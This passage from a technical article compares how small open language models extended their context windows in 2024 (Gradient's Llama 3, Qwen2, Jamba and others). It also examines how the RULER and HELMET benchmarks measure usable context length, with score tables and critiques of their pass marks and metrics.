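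The four stages took about 1,600 GPU-hours, or about $2,300 at Crusoe's price of $1.45 per GPU-hour, excluding failed runs and the chat training that followed. Feil and Pekelis put the cost of training the 8B model at $12.83 per million tokens, but the model card's figures for the last stage work out at $1.28, a tenth of that. Their estimate probably has a misplaced decimal point. The hardware requirement has since fallen, and Hugging Face's *Training Beyond 1M Tokens* shows how to train on a million-token sequence using one machine with eight H100 GPUs.

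The data was the weaker part of Gradient's work. Gradient started from SlimPajama, which Fu and colleagues had also used, and joined filtered texts until they reached the target length. For the chat training, it used UltraChat, a set of AI-written conversations, and had GPT-4 rephrase and expand parts of it. Huang warned that a model will never learn to look further back if the last 200 tokens of every example are enough to answer the question. Joined texts pose a similar risk, because a document rarely depends on an unrelated one half a million tokens earlier. LWM's last stage, by contrast, used only single long books.

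Gradient then made a version with a 4-million-token window, but the method began to fail at that length. Huang told Latent Space that quality dropped, and suspected that the base had grown large enough for rounding errors to matter. Pekelis said needle-test results were near-perfect up to about 2 million tokens, half the window.

Other groups soon extended the same family with more data. Princeton's ProLong extended Llama 3 8B to 512K using 41 billion tokens, almost 30 times as many as Gradient used to reach twice that length. *From 128K to 4M* (2025) produced 1M, 2M and 4M versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which already had a 128K window.

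### Training at 32K and stretching at use

Alibaba trained Qwen2 mostly on sequences of 4,096 tokens, then lengthened them to 32,768 near the end and raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to 1 million. It did no training at 128K. To get there, the software applies YaRN with a factor of 4 when it runs the model. Qwen2's technical report adds dual chunk attention, which cuts a long text into chunks and renumbers positions so that no distance exceeds the trained range. Qwen2.5 used the same approach for its 7B and 14B models. (Qwen2 itself had no 14B model. The "A14B" in one of its names refers to the active parameters of a 57-billion-parameter model with a shorter window.)

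This saves a great deal of computation in training, but users have to turn on the longer window themselves. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's configuration file sets the limit at 32,768 tokens, and the model card explains which lines to add for longer inputs. Adding them may make answers to short prompts slightly worse, because vLLM, which Alibaba recommends, stretches the window by the same factor whatever the length of the input. The card therefore advises adding the lines only when long inputs are needed.

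The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, from January 2025, describes 7B and 14B models that Alibaba trained on sequences of up to 256K tokens. Alibaba then stretched their context windows by the same factor of 4, to 1M tokens.

InternLM2.5-7B-Chat-1M, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also needs a software setting to reach its full context window. The model card specifies a scaling factor of 2.5 for million-token prompts, and its example uses four A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

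Short sequences can also train a model on long distances between tokens more directly. *LongRecipe* (2024) extended Llama 3 8B to 128K with sequences of only 38,400 tokens, by spreading the tokens' position numbers over the whole 128K range. Training took 104 steps and 384 million tokens on two GPUs.

### Jamba: fewer attention layers, a smaller cache

Jamba-1.5-Mini avoids much of the cost by using attention in only one layer out of eight. The other seven are Mamba layers, a type of state-space model. Where attention keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, a Mamba layer keeps a single state of fixed size and updates it at each token:

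hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

Here xₜ is the input at token t, h is the state and y is the output. The layer computes A, B and C from the current token, so it can keep the information in its state, let it fade or add new information. The state is the same size after 256,000 tokens as after 1,000, and each new token takes the same amount of computation.

The drawback is that everything the layer retains from the earlier text has to fit into that state. A name or number from far back may no longer be there in exact form, whereas attention can still look it up. Jamba includes a few attention layers for this purpose. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) compares four designs, each trained on 100 billion tokens: the original Mamba and the newer Mamba-2, with and without attention layers. Mamba-2 beat Mamba without attention, but the original Mamba with attention did best of all. AI21's team suspects that Mamba-2's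 main advantage, a larger state, matters less when attention layers "can pool information from the entire context." The Mamba layers also process tokens in order, so Jamba doesn't need RoPE and avoids the problem of rescaling it.

Jamba-1.5-Mini's memory saving follows from the cache formula. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention layers and needs 128 KiB of cache per token. Jamba-1.5-Mini has the same number of key-value heads but only four attention layers, so it needs 16 KiB. At 256K tokens, Llama's cache takes 32 GB and Jamba's takes 4 GB, which matches AI21's figures.

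Jamba is the extreme case, but the models in the table differ widely even without Mamba layers. These amounts come from the models' published dimensions, at 2 bytes per number:

| Model | Parameters | Cache for 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Command R (March 2024) | 35B | 160 GiB |
| Phi-3 mini | 3.8B | 48 GiB |
| Mistral NeMo | 12B | 20 GiB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 16 GiB |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6B | 7 GiB |
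| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2B | 4 GiB |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 52B | 2 GiB |

Phi-3 mini has less than half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but needs three times the cache, because each of its query heads has its own keys and values. The first Command R had the same design, but Cohere switched to shared key-value heads in a new version in August 2024.

It is debatable whether Jamba-1.5-Mini counts as a small model. It is a mixture of experts in which every second layer contains 16 sub-networks, and the model uses two of them for each token. Only 12 billion of its 52 billion parameters are used for each token, so it runs at roughly the speed of a 12-billion-parameter model. AI21 compares it with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on that basis. But the hardware has to hold all 52 billion parameters, which take up 104 GB at 2 bytes each, and AI21 measured the model's speed on two 80 GB cards.

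For a single user, Jamba's small cache does not make up for its large weights. With one full 128K prompt, Llama 3.1 8B needs about 32 GB of memory in total and Jamba about 106 GB. Jamba needs less only with seven or more simultaneous conversations, so it suits a company serving many long documents at once better than someone with one graphics card. Its total parameter count is well above the limit of 35 billion, but it is included here because it was the main alternative to a pure attention model in 2024 and many long-context tests include it.

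### What the makers offered as evidence

Most makers relied on the needle test. Zhipu AI published a chart of results for its 9B GLM-4 model at 1M tokens, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory described InternLM2.5 as nearly perfect at the same length. The laboratory also cited LongBench, a set of more realistic tasks, but most of those average only 5,000 to 15,000 words, so they are weak evidence of how well a model uses a 1M-token window. Alibaba reported almost flawless needle results for Qwen2-7B up to 128K tokens.

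Gradient added needle results to its model card on 10 May, nearly two weeks after the card went up, according to Gradient AI's edit history. Feil and Pekelis later reported perfect retrieval. Huang considered the needle test a minimum that a model has to pass before it has any chance at harder work, and his team also tested the model on NVIDIA's RULER. In the slides in *How Gradient Extended Llama 3’s Context Length to 1M on Crusoe* (2024), Petersen and Pekelis claim fourth place on RULER without saying which size of model earned that rank.

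Meta also tested the models with several needles hidden in the same text. Llama 3.1 8B recovered 98.8% of what it was asked for, compared with 84.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 75.0% for Llama 3.2 1B, although all three have the same advertised window. In Meta's tests on InfiniteBench, whose inputs average about 100,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 65.1% of the multiple-choice questions about novels.

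On those questions Jamba-1.5-Mini scored 76.9%, and on open questions about novels it scored 40.6 against Llama's 27.1. AI21's main claim was a RULER score of 86.1 at 256K, which made the two Jamba models the only ones with a confirmed effective length of 256K. AI21 ran these tests itself, but it chose harder tests than most. *Jamba-1.5* acknowledges that benchmarks are only partly related to success in real applications.

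Microsoft's first model card for Phi-3 mini listed tests of summarizing and answering questions about long documents. Within two months, in June 2024, the company replaced the model with an improved version under the same name and published RULER scores for both. At 128K tokens, the original scored 43.3 and the update scored 65.6. A result for "Phi-3 mini 128K" may therefore refer to either version.

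Mistral provided the least evidence of how much of the window its model could use. Its announcement of NeMo compared the model with rivals on short tasks and gave no long-context result. The chat version's configuration file set the maximum at 1,024,000 tokens, eight times the advertised window, and programs that used this value tried to reserve memory for that many tokens.

### Windows in late 2026

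Open models of similar size now typically have windows of 256K. Belcak and colleagues list Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B at that length, which is twice the window of Llama 3.1 8B but a quarter of the window claimed for GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M in 2024. Neither uses full attention in every layer. Three of every four layers in Qwen 3.6 27B are Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size state as Mamba does, and some of Gemma's layers attend to only the last 1,024 tokens. The one open-weight model on their list with a 1M window, GLM 5.2, is so large that it needs several GPUs.

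## From April 2024: measuring the usable window with RULER

By the spring of 2024, near-perfect needle results were so common that they no longer separated good long-context models from poor ones. In April, researchers at NVIDIA published a harder set of tests, *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024). *RULER* kept the needle test as one of 13 tasks. In the others, a model has to pick one needle out of many similar ones, follow a chain of references, count words or answer questions. A later revision of the paper covered 15 open-weight models and two closed ones.

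At 128K tokens, LWM, Yi-34B and GLM-4 9B found the plain needle in every prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B found it in 99.6% of them. When the harder tasks were included, these four models averaged between 65 and 83 over all 13 tasks at the same length.

### Thirteen tasks in four groups

Software generates the prompts, so a tester can make them any length. Most of the needles are sentences such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345." Here "long-context" is the key and 12345 is the value. The question at the end of the prompt gives the key and asks for the value.

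| Group | What the prompt contains | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | One number among repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky | The number |
| Retrieval | One number in essays by Paul Graham (the plain needle test) | The number |
| Retrieval | One 32-digit code in the same essays | The code |
| Retrieval | Four numbers with different keys, in essays | The number for one key |
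| Retrieval | Nothing but needles, with words as keys and numbers as values | The number for one key |
| Retrieval | Nothing but needles, with 32-digit codes as keys and values | The code for one key |
| Retrieval | Four numbers that share a key, in essays | All four numbers |
| Retrieval | Four numbers with different keys, in essays | All four numbers |
| Variable tracking | "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and so on to X5, scattered among repeated sentences | The five names that stand for 12345 |
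| Word counting | A list in which ten words appear 30 times each and the rest 3 times each | The ten common words |
| Word counting | Made-up words, a few of them much more frequent than the rest | The three most frequent words |
| Question answering | Many paragraphs, one of which answers the question | The answer |
| Question answering | Many paragraphs, several of which the model has to combine | The answer |

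Hsieh and colleagues intended the artificial tasks to stand in for real ones. Variable tracking imitates following a character who appears in a novel under her name, a nickname and "she". Word counting imitates summarizing, where the relevant information is spread over the whole text. The question-answering tasks use questions and paragraphs from two datasets, SQuAD and HotpotQA. A HotpotQA question might be where a film's director was born, when one paragraph names the director and another gives the birthplace.

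In the second counting task, word frequencies follow a fixed rule:

occurrences of the k-th most frequent word = N × k^(−α) / ζ(α)

N is the number of words in the text, and α is 2 in the standard test. The zeta function ζ makes the shares add up to 1. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore the most frequent "word", which is a row of dots. The three words the model has to return make up about 15%, 7% and 4% of the text, and the next one makes up 2.4%. A lower α brings these shares closer together and makes the task harder.

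To choose the tasks, Hsieh and colleagues ran 18 candidates on eight models and dropped five whose results closely matched those of another task. They kept tasks that most models did well at 4K tokens, so that any decline at greater lengths would be visible.

Each model answers 500 prompts for each of 13 tasks at six lengths: 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K. That is 39,000 prompts, or about 1.7 billion tokens. The software writes the opening words of the answer, such as "The special magic number for long-context mentioned in the provided text is", so that the model fills in the answer and doesn't refuse or add explanations. The score for each task is the share of the expected items that appear in the output, and a model's result at each length is the unweighted average of its task scores.

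### Scores up to 128K tokens

Hsieh and colleagues defined a model's effective length as the longest tested length at which its average score is above 85.6, which is what the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored at 4K tokens, its full window. For models without chat training, the threshold is 79.4, the base version's score.

NVIDIA keeps a leaderboard on the project's page that includes models missing from the paper. The last column of this table shows each model's 128K score divided by its 4K score.

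| Model | Claimed length | Effective length | 4K | 32K | 128K | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 256K | >128K | 95.6 | 94.6 | 90.0 | 94% |
| MegaBeam-Mistral 7B | 512K | 32K | 93.8 | 89.2 | 83.7 | 89% |
| GLM-4 9B | 1M | 64K | 94.7 | 89.9 | 83.1 | 88% |
| ProLong 8B | 512K | 32K | 94.5 | 89.3 | 81.6 | 86% |
| Yi-34B | 200K | 32K | 93.3 | 87.5 | 77.3 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 32K | 95.5 | 87.4 | 77.0 | 81% |
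| Command R (March 2024) | 128K | 32K | 93.8 | 89.5 | 76.0 | 81% |
| Command R (August 2024) | 128K | 64K | 94.7 | 90.8 | 74.7 | 79% |
| Gradient Llama 3 8B | 1M | 16K | 92.8 | 79.9 | 69.5 | 75% |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 1M | 4K | 88.1 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 78% |
| Phi-3 mini | 128K | 32K | 92.2 | 87.5 | 66.7 | 72% |
| LWM 7B | 1M | <4K | 82.3 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 79% |
| Phi-3 medium | 128K | 32K | 93.3 | 86.8 | 46.1 | 49% |
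| Mistral NeMo | 128K | 16K | 87.8 | 69.0 | 19.0 | 22% |
| *Larger models* | | | | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | >128K | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 128K | 64K | 96.6 | 93.2 | 81.2 | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 96.5 | 94.8 | 66.6 | 69% |
| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 32K | 96.9 | 94.1 | 53.7 | 55% |

Jamba-1.5-Mini is the only one of these small models that passes at 128K. The claimed length is a poor guide to how well the others perform. Of the four with a claimed window of 1M tokens, only GLM-4 9B beats Llama 3.1 8B at any of the six lengths.

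Hsieh and colleagues compared versions of LWM trained on sequences of different lengths. Versions trained on longer sequences generally scored better, and scores dropped sharply once the input exceeded the training length. But at 256K tokens, the 1M version did worse than the 512K version. The researchers suspect that the 1M version had too little training to adapt to its new RoPE base.

Larger models usually do better. Among the Yi models with 200K windows, the 34B version scored higher than the 6B at 4K and lost less as the text grew. The Llama 3.1 models are an exception. The 70B model is ahead of the 8B model up to 64K, where they score 88.4 and 84.7, but at 128K it falls more than 10 points behind. Phi-3 medium is likewise 20 points behind the much smaller Phi-3 mini at 128K. (NVIDIA's score for the mini, 66.7, is close to the 65.6 that Microsoft reported for the updated version of June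 2024, so NVIDIA probably tested that one.)

### Effective length by type of task

The paper also gives a score for each group of tasks. The top row here shows Llama 2 7B's scores at 4K, which serve as the pass marks.

| Model | Input | Retrieval | Variable tracking | Word counting | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4K | 96.9 | 89.7 | 84.8 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4K | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.0 | 74.1 |
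| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 92.6 | 70.4 | 36.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 78.9 | 59.2 | 39.8 | 47.6 |
| GLM-4 9B | 128K | 94.4 | 97.7 | 49.7 | 63.6 |
| Yi-34B | 128K | 90.2 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| Phi-3 medium | 128K | 51.3 | 26.0 | 43.8 | 38.0 |
| LWM 7B | 128K | 83.4 | 15.2 | 29.1 | 52.6 |

By these marks, Llama 3.1 8B has an effective length of 8K tokens for word counting, 64K for retrieval and variable tracking, and 128K for question answering, while its overall rating is 32K. Someone looking for one clause in a long contract could reasonably give the model far more text than someone tallying everything in it.

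Scores fall earliest on word counting. Llama 3.1 8B's word-counting score drops from 90.1 at 8K tokens to 54.1 at 32K, where its retrieval score is still 99.6. The overall average hides much of this decline because eight of the 13 tasks are retrieval tasks. If the four task groups had equal weight, the model's score at 128K would be 64.5 instead of 77.0.

The pass mark for question answering is very low because Llama 2 got only half the answers right. LWM therefore passes this task at 128K, although its overall score is too low to pass even at 4K.

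### How Yi-34B goes wrong

Hsieh and colleagues tested Yi-34B on harder versions of the tasks, with inputs of up to 256K tokens, to see what kinds of mistakes lowered the scores. 01.AI claims a window of 200K tokens for the model, so some of the errors at the longest length may come from exceeding that limit.

Yi was almost perfect at finding a number attached to a word. When the needle was a 32-digit code, it sometimes returned only part of the code once the input exceeded 128K tokens. Similar needles caused more trouble, and when the whole text consisted of needles, accuracy at 256K was about 40 points lower than with a single needle. Yi often returned a value near the right one in the text, so it seems to have found roughly the right place but not the exact key.

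Asking for eight needles instead of one lowered the score by about 15 points. When several values shared a key, Yi often repeated some values and left others out. These incomplete answers are harder to notice than outright failures because every item in them is correct.

Some models copied text from the prompt instead of answering. For the task with ten common words, the prompt begins with a short worked example. At 128K tokens, more than 80% of Yi's outputs repeated a string from that example, which never happened with short inputs. Without the example, Yi copied the beginning of the word list instead. LWM also copied a lot, but Mixtral, a larger model from Mistral, did so less. A low score on this task can therefore mean that a model copied text without trying to count, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how well it could have counted.

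In variable tracking, Yi's mistakes included returning nothing and naming variables from a different chain. Models that did not copy text from the context made the same mistakes. Longer chains lowered Yi's accuracy at every context length, while additional chains lowered it most beyond 128K tokens.

The models sometimes answered from memory rather than from the text. Mistral 7B, asked for the most common words in a list, sometimes replied with "the", "an" and "a", which are common in English but were not the right answer. As the researchers added irrelevant paragraphs to the question-answering tasks, Yi's accuracy fell towards its level with no paragraphs at all, and some of its wrong answers were the same ones it gave without any text. This may be the most troublesome failure for users, because a plausible answer gives no sign that the model has ignored the document.

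### How much depends on the pass mark

A single cutoff can give very different models the same rating. Gradient's 8B model and Mistral NeMo both have an effective length of 16K, but at 128K Gradient's model scores 69.5 and NeMo scores 19.0. The cutoff can also exaggerate small differences. The August version of Command R has twice the effective length of the March version but scores slightly lower at 128K.

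Small differences in score near the 85.6 threshold can greatly change a model's effective length. Gradient's model scores 85.7 at 16K tokens, so its effective length is 16K, while InternLM2.5 scores 85.5 at 8K, so its effective length is 4K. If the first score were 0.2 points lower and the second 0.2 points higher, both models would be rated 8K. At 128K they score almost the same, 69.5 and 68.9.

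Chance alone could produce differences of that size. Each score rests on 13 × 500 = 6,500 answers. If every answer were simply right or wrong, the standard error near the pass mark would be

√(0.856 × 0.144 / 6,500) ≈ 0.0044

or about 0.4 points. The pass mark is itself a measured score with a similar error.

The mark of 85.6 may itself be wrong. Llama 2's four group scores average 87.2 when each task counts equally. For the other models in the table of group scores, the same calculation matches the published overall score to within a tenth of a point. With a mark of 87.2, the effective lengths of GLM-4 9B and GPT-4 Turbo would fall from 64K to 32K, and Phi-3 medium's would fall from 32K to 16K.

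Companies soon began to use the mark in their advertising. In the blog post *Long Context, But Actually*, AI21's co-chief executive, Shoham (2024), praised NVIDIA for setting a "passing grade" and listed AI21's model among those whose claimed and effective lengths agree. Shoham rounded the mark to 85, which would be enough to double the effective length of InternLM2.5 to 8K.

NVIDIA doesn't apply the passing score consistently on its leaderboard either. Several entries with an asterisk, which means that the model's own developers reported the scores, have a longer effective length than those scores justify. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M is listed at more than 128K with a score of 84.4 at 128K, and Qwen3-4B is listed at 64K with a score of 77.8. The scores at each length are much more useful than the effective length.

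### Measuring the decline instead

Hsieh and colleagues ranked the models by two weighted averages instead of by effective length. In one, the weights rise steadily from 1 at 4K to 6 at 128K, for users who mostly have long inputs. In the other, they fall from 6 to 1. MegaBeam-Mistral 7B beats Llama 3.1 70B 87.3 to 85.5 on the first average and loses 91.0 to 93.7 on the second, so the better choice depends on how long the user's inputs are.

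Both averages still favour models that are good at short texts. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, proposed a measure called LongScore that removes this advantage:

LongScore at length l = (S − B) / B

S is the model's score at length l, and B is its base ability, the average of its scores at 2K, 4K and 6K tokens. A LongScore of −20% means the model scores a fifth below its base ability. Yang and colleagues average the values for lengths from 8K to 128K.

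Applying LongScore to four models from the RULER paper, with the 4K score as B, changed their order. Yi-34B (−7.5%) moved ahead of Llama 3.1 70B (−8.6%), and LWM (−13.9%) moved ahead of Phi-3 medium (−15.1%). But Phi-3 medium has a higher RULER score than LWM at every length up to 64K, where it leads by 78.6 to 68.1. LWM overtakes it only at 128K.

Yang and colleagues also built their own test, in which a program mixes a relevant article with unrelated ones until the text reaches the required length. Its eight tasks include retrieval, counting, summarizing and answering questions. For the question-answering tasks, they discarded questions that a model could answer without the text. They ran the Qwen2.5 models with YaRN, as Alibaba recommends for inputs above 32K tokens.

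| Model | Base ability | Average, 8K–128K | LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

The models rank in the same order by ordinary average as by base ability, which supports the complaint that the average mostly measures skill at short texts. Llama 3.1 8B keeps far more of its score than the Qwen models as the input gets longer. On one task that involves counting, it starts behind Qwen2.5 7B and overtakes it at 128K.

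LongScore has the opposite weakness, since it ranks Llama 3.2 1B above both Qwen models even though the 1B model's average on long texts is only about half of theirs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the score fluctuates when a model's base ability is low.

LongScore can also favor a method because of its result at a single length. In the paper's comparison of two ways to extend a window, position interpolation scored slightly higher than NTK scaling, a rule for raising the RoPE base, at every length but the longest. There it scored 0.4 against 12.9 for NTK scaling, which gave NTK scaling a LongScore 9 points higher. LongScore is useful for judging how well developers extended a given model, but the actual scores at 64K are a better guide for choosing a model for 64K documents.

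### Jamba-1.5-Mini at 256K tokens

*Jamba-1.5* reports that the Mini model scored 86.1 at 256K tokens in AI21's own run of RULER, which added 256K as a seventh length. Mini scored 89.8 at 128K in the same run, close to the 90.0 on NVIDIA's leaderboard. NVIDIA's entry for Mini lacks the asterisk given to Jamba-1.5-Large, which indicates that NVIDIA tested Mini itself. NVIDIA lists no results beyond 128K, so only AI21's run supports the 256K score. That score is half a point above the pass mark and would fail if the mark were 87.2. Even so, Mini loses only 9.6 points between 4K and 256K, while MegaBeam-Mistral 7B, which declines least among the other small models in the table, loses 10.1 by 128K.

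The mixture of Mamba and attention layers cannot be the only reason for Jamba-1.5's improvement. Hsieh and colleagues tested the base version of the first Jamba model, which has the same design, and it scored 51.4 at 128K, with an effective length of only 4K. Chat training usually raises scores somewhat, but for LWM the difference at 128K was just 6 points. AI21 says it trained Jamba-1.5 further on long documents and then on artificial long-context examples. In some of these examples, a question about one document was placed in a longer text of similar documents, much like RULER's question-answering tasks. This training probably explains much of the improvement, though it may have helped more on RULER than it would on other tasks.

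AI21 could not reproduce NVIDIA's results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. NVIDIA had measured 94.4 at 128K, but AI21 found that the model often refused or failed to answer, and its own run at 256K gave 65.1. AI21 suggests that Google had changed the model since NVIDIA tested a preview version. The test set-up may also have contributed, because NVIDIA's method prevents refusals by supplying the start of the model's answer, which many online services do not allow.

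### What RULER leaves out

RULER reports one score per length and doesn't systematically vary where the important text appears, so it can't show whether a model does worse with information in the middle of the input. Hsieh and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also warn that a high score at 4K doesn't mean a model is reliable at that length, because they chose tasks for being easy at 4K. Harder versions produced much lower scores even on short inputs.

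The RULER paper reports little testing of how much the wording of the prompt matters. Results for Mistral NeMo suggest that details of the set-up can matter a lot. At 4K tokens, Jo and colleagues measured a RULER score of about 95, while the leaderboard lists 87.8. That gap is many times the sampling error, although the two scores at 128K are nearly the same, at 20 and 19. NVIDIA's *Long-context*, a documentation page for its current testing software, notes that starting the answer for the model may not suit chat models or models that reason before answering. It also offers a version of the test that leaves this step out.

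In 2025 a successor, *RULERv2*, replaced the 13 tasks with three series that start with simple retrieval and get harder step by step, which makes it easier to see where a model starts to fail. All 31 models tested got worse as inputs grew longer. Even the best open-weight models had trouble with basic retrieval and copying. Models did better when they retrieved the relevant text before solving the problem. In NVIDIA's example scores for this test, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, which is much larger than the 2024 models discussed here, falls from 87.3 at 8K to 78.2 at 128K and 36.1 at 1M.

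RULER's most serious limitation is that Hsieh and colleagues could not check whether tracking variables or counting words predicts how well a model follows a story or summarizes a report, because they had too few realistic long tasks that were easy to grade. They recommend RULER as a quick check of a model's behaviour and prefer realistic tests where these exist. Later that year, HELMET also preferred realistic tests and criticized the field's reliance on synthetic tasks.

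## From mid-2024: tests on books, retrieved documents and tasks that need the whole input

From mid-2024, several research groups built tests closer to real use, because people who give a model a contract, a novel or a few hundred search results usually want it to do more than find one hidden sentence. The small open models of 2024 did well when the answer was in a single passage. With long inputs, they did much worse at comparing or citing many passages, and on some tasks that need the whole input they did no better than guessing.

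The tasks differ in how much of the input the answer depends on, so overlooking a passage affects the answer more in some tasks than in others.

| What the answer depends on | Example | Cost of overlooking one passage |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | Finding a date in a pile of search results | Everything if the date is in that passage, otherwise nothing |
| Many passages, compared | Picking the ten most relevant results out of hundreds | A slightly worse list |
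| A whole story or case | Summarizing a novel | An incomplete or mistaken account |
| Many examples of one pattern | Learning to sort questions into types | Very little, because other examples show the same pattern |
| Every step in order | Following a ball under a cup through thousands of swaps | Often the whole answer |

A model that scores low on a long input may do just as badly with 8K tokens, in which case length is not the problem and a shorter prompt will not help.

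### The seven categories of HELMET

In October 2024, researchers at Princeton and Intel published *HELMET*, a set of tests meant to cover the main uses of long prompts. They tested 59 models on inputs of 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K tokens.

| Category | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Finds a value in a long list of keys and values, or a needle among similar needles | Share of answers that contain the value |
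| Retrieved passages | Answers a factual question from 100-word Wikipedia passages | Share of answers that contain the right text |
| Re-ranking | Lists the ten web passages most relevant to a search query | Quality of the ranking |
| Citations | Writes a long answer and names the supporting passages after each sentence | Average of correctness and citation quality |
| Many examples | Learns from labelled examples to sort short texts into 6 to 151 classes | Share sorted correctly |
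| Long-document questions | Answers questions about novels and film scripts | Accuracy, word overlap or a grade from GPT-4o, depending on the dataset |
| Summaries | Summarizes a novel or the documents of a lawsuit | Grade from GPT-4o |

The wrong passages in these tests are harder to dismiss than the essays in a needle test. For the factual questions, a search program picks passages that match the question well but do not contain the answer, and these surround the right passage. In the sorting tasks, arbitrary numbers replace labels such as "location", so a model cannot guess what 17 stands for and has to learn it from the examples.

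The re-ranking score gives more credit for placing good passages near the top:

score = (sum of gᵢ / log₂(i + 1) over the ten places) / (the same sum for the best possible list)

Here gᵢ is the value of the passage in place i. A passage in tenth place counts for 29% as much as it would in first place.

The researchers measured every input with Llama 2's tokenizer so that all models received the same text. Llama 3's tokenizer fits more characters into each token, so at the rates Meta gives for English, a 128K input in these tests is about 105,000 tokens for Llama 3.1, well inside its window.

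### Grading summaries with GPT-4o

Most earlier benchmarks graded summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE barely distinguishes good summaries from bad ones. A Mistral 7B model that repeated a single sentence hundreds of times scored 12.3. On summaries of novels at 128K tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.3 and GPT-4o scored 17.0.

For HELMET, GPT-4o breaks the reference summary into separate claims and checks how many of them the model's summary supports (recall). It also checks how many of the summary's sentences the reference supports (precision), and whether the text is fluent:

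score = fluency × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Fluency is either 0 or 1, so the repeated sentence scores 0. On the same novels, GPT-4o now scored 32.9 and Llama 3.1 8B 15.3. If every sentence in a summary were correct, a score of 15.3 would mean it covered about a twelfth of the reference's points, and 32.9 about a fifth.

GPT-4o graded its own summaries along with the others, which could have favoured it. The results show little sign of this, since Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly higher, at 34.5. On a small sample, the researchers' judgments agreed closely with GPT-4o's. Most disagreements concerned claims that a summary only partly supported, and GPT-4o was usually more lenient on these.

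Prompts can matter as much as grading. On an older benchmark's multiple-choice questions about novels, Llama 3.2 3B scored 2.2%, far below the 25% that guessing would give. With HELMET's instructions and its method of reading answers, the same model scored 42%. *HELMET* attributes much of the improvement to two worked examples in each prompt, but in a separate comparison the examples raised this score only from 36% to 40%. Clearer instructions or better reading of the answers probably account for most of the improvement. The new set-up raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on open questions from 15.5 to 40.3 but lowered its multiple-choice score from 67.2% to 49.0%.

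### What a perfect needle score predicts

HELMET compared how 35 chat models ranked on artificial and realistic tasks at 128K tokens. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. No artificial task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the realistic categories. The original needle test was among the weaker predictors because most models scored close to either 100% or zero, making them hard to rank. RULER's overall average was not much better, but its tasks with many similar needles were. Questions on retrieved passages were the best predictor, and the paper recommends them for quick checks during development.

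The needle test can miss a lot, as three models with perfect scores on it show. For *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, four Princeton researchers, three of them from the HELMET team, applied Fu and colleagues' training recipe to Llama 3 8B and compared the result with two of Meta's models. All scores except the needle scores are averages over 32K and 64K tokens.

| Test | Llama 3 8B with Fu and colleagues' recipe | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
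|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall | 95.8 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Retrieved passages | 52.1 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| Re-ranking | 23.1 | 37.0 | 49.2 |

The two 8-billion-parameter models differ by less than 4 points on recall but by almost 14 on re-ranking, so a developer using only needle tests would have had no reason to keep improving the recipe.

A poor needle score can also be misleading. In HELMET's tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 36 on the plain needle test at 128K but had the best re-ranking score of any model at that length.

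### Scores of the small models

This table gives *HELMET* scores for chat versions of the small open models, with GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) for comparison. Each cell shows the score at 8K tokens and then at 128K.

| Model | Recall | Retrieved passages | Re-ranking | Citations | Long-document questions | Summaries | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 → 99.9 | 73.9 → 70.2 | 86.9 → 50.0 | 45.4 → 44.3 | 41.8 → 59.3 | 28.3 → 43.2 | 82.6 → 86.3 |
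| ProLong 8B | 99.4 → 98.8 | 67.4 → 63.2 | 60.4 → 22.5 | 34.6 → 1.4 | 28.3 → 43.9 | 21.7 → 29.2 | 69.1 → 86.5 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 98.4 → 90.0 | 65.2 → 57.3 | 62.1 → 14.6 | 14.4 → 3.1 | 35.9 → 54.2 | 17.1 → 18.1 | 81.0 → 91.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 → 95.2 | 70.8 → 59.5 | 67.0 → 14.0 | 36.3 → 2.9 | 25.2 → 43.2 | 21.3 → 27.0 | 71.3 → 83.9 |
| MegaBeam-Mistral 7B | 97.8 → 89.6 | 64.7 → 57.0 | 56.4 → 14.7 | 22.0 → 4.0 | 20.7 → 37.3 | 20.3 → 28.9 | 72.1 → 86.2 |
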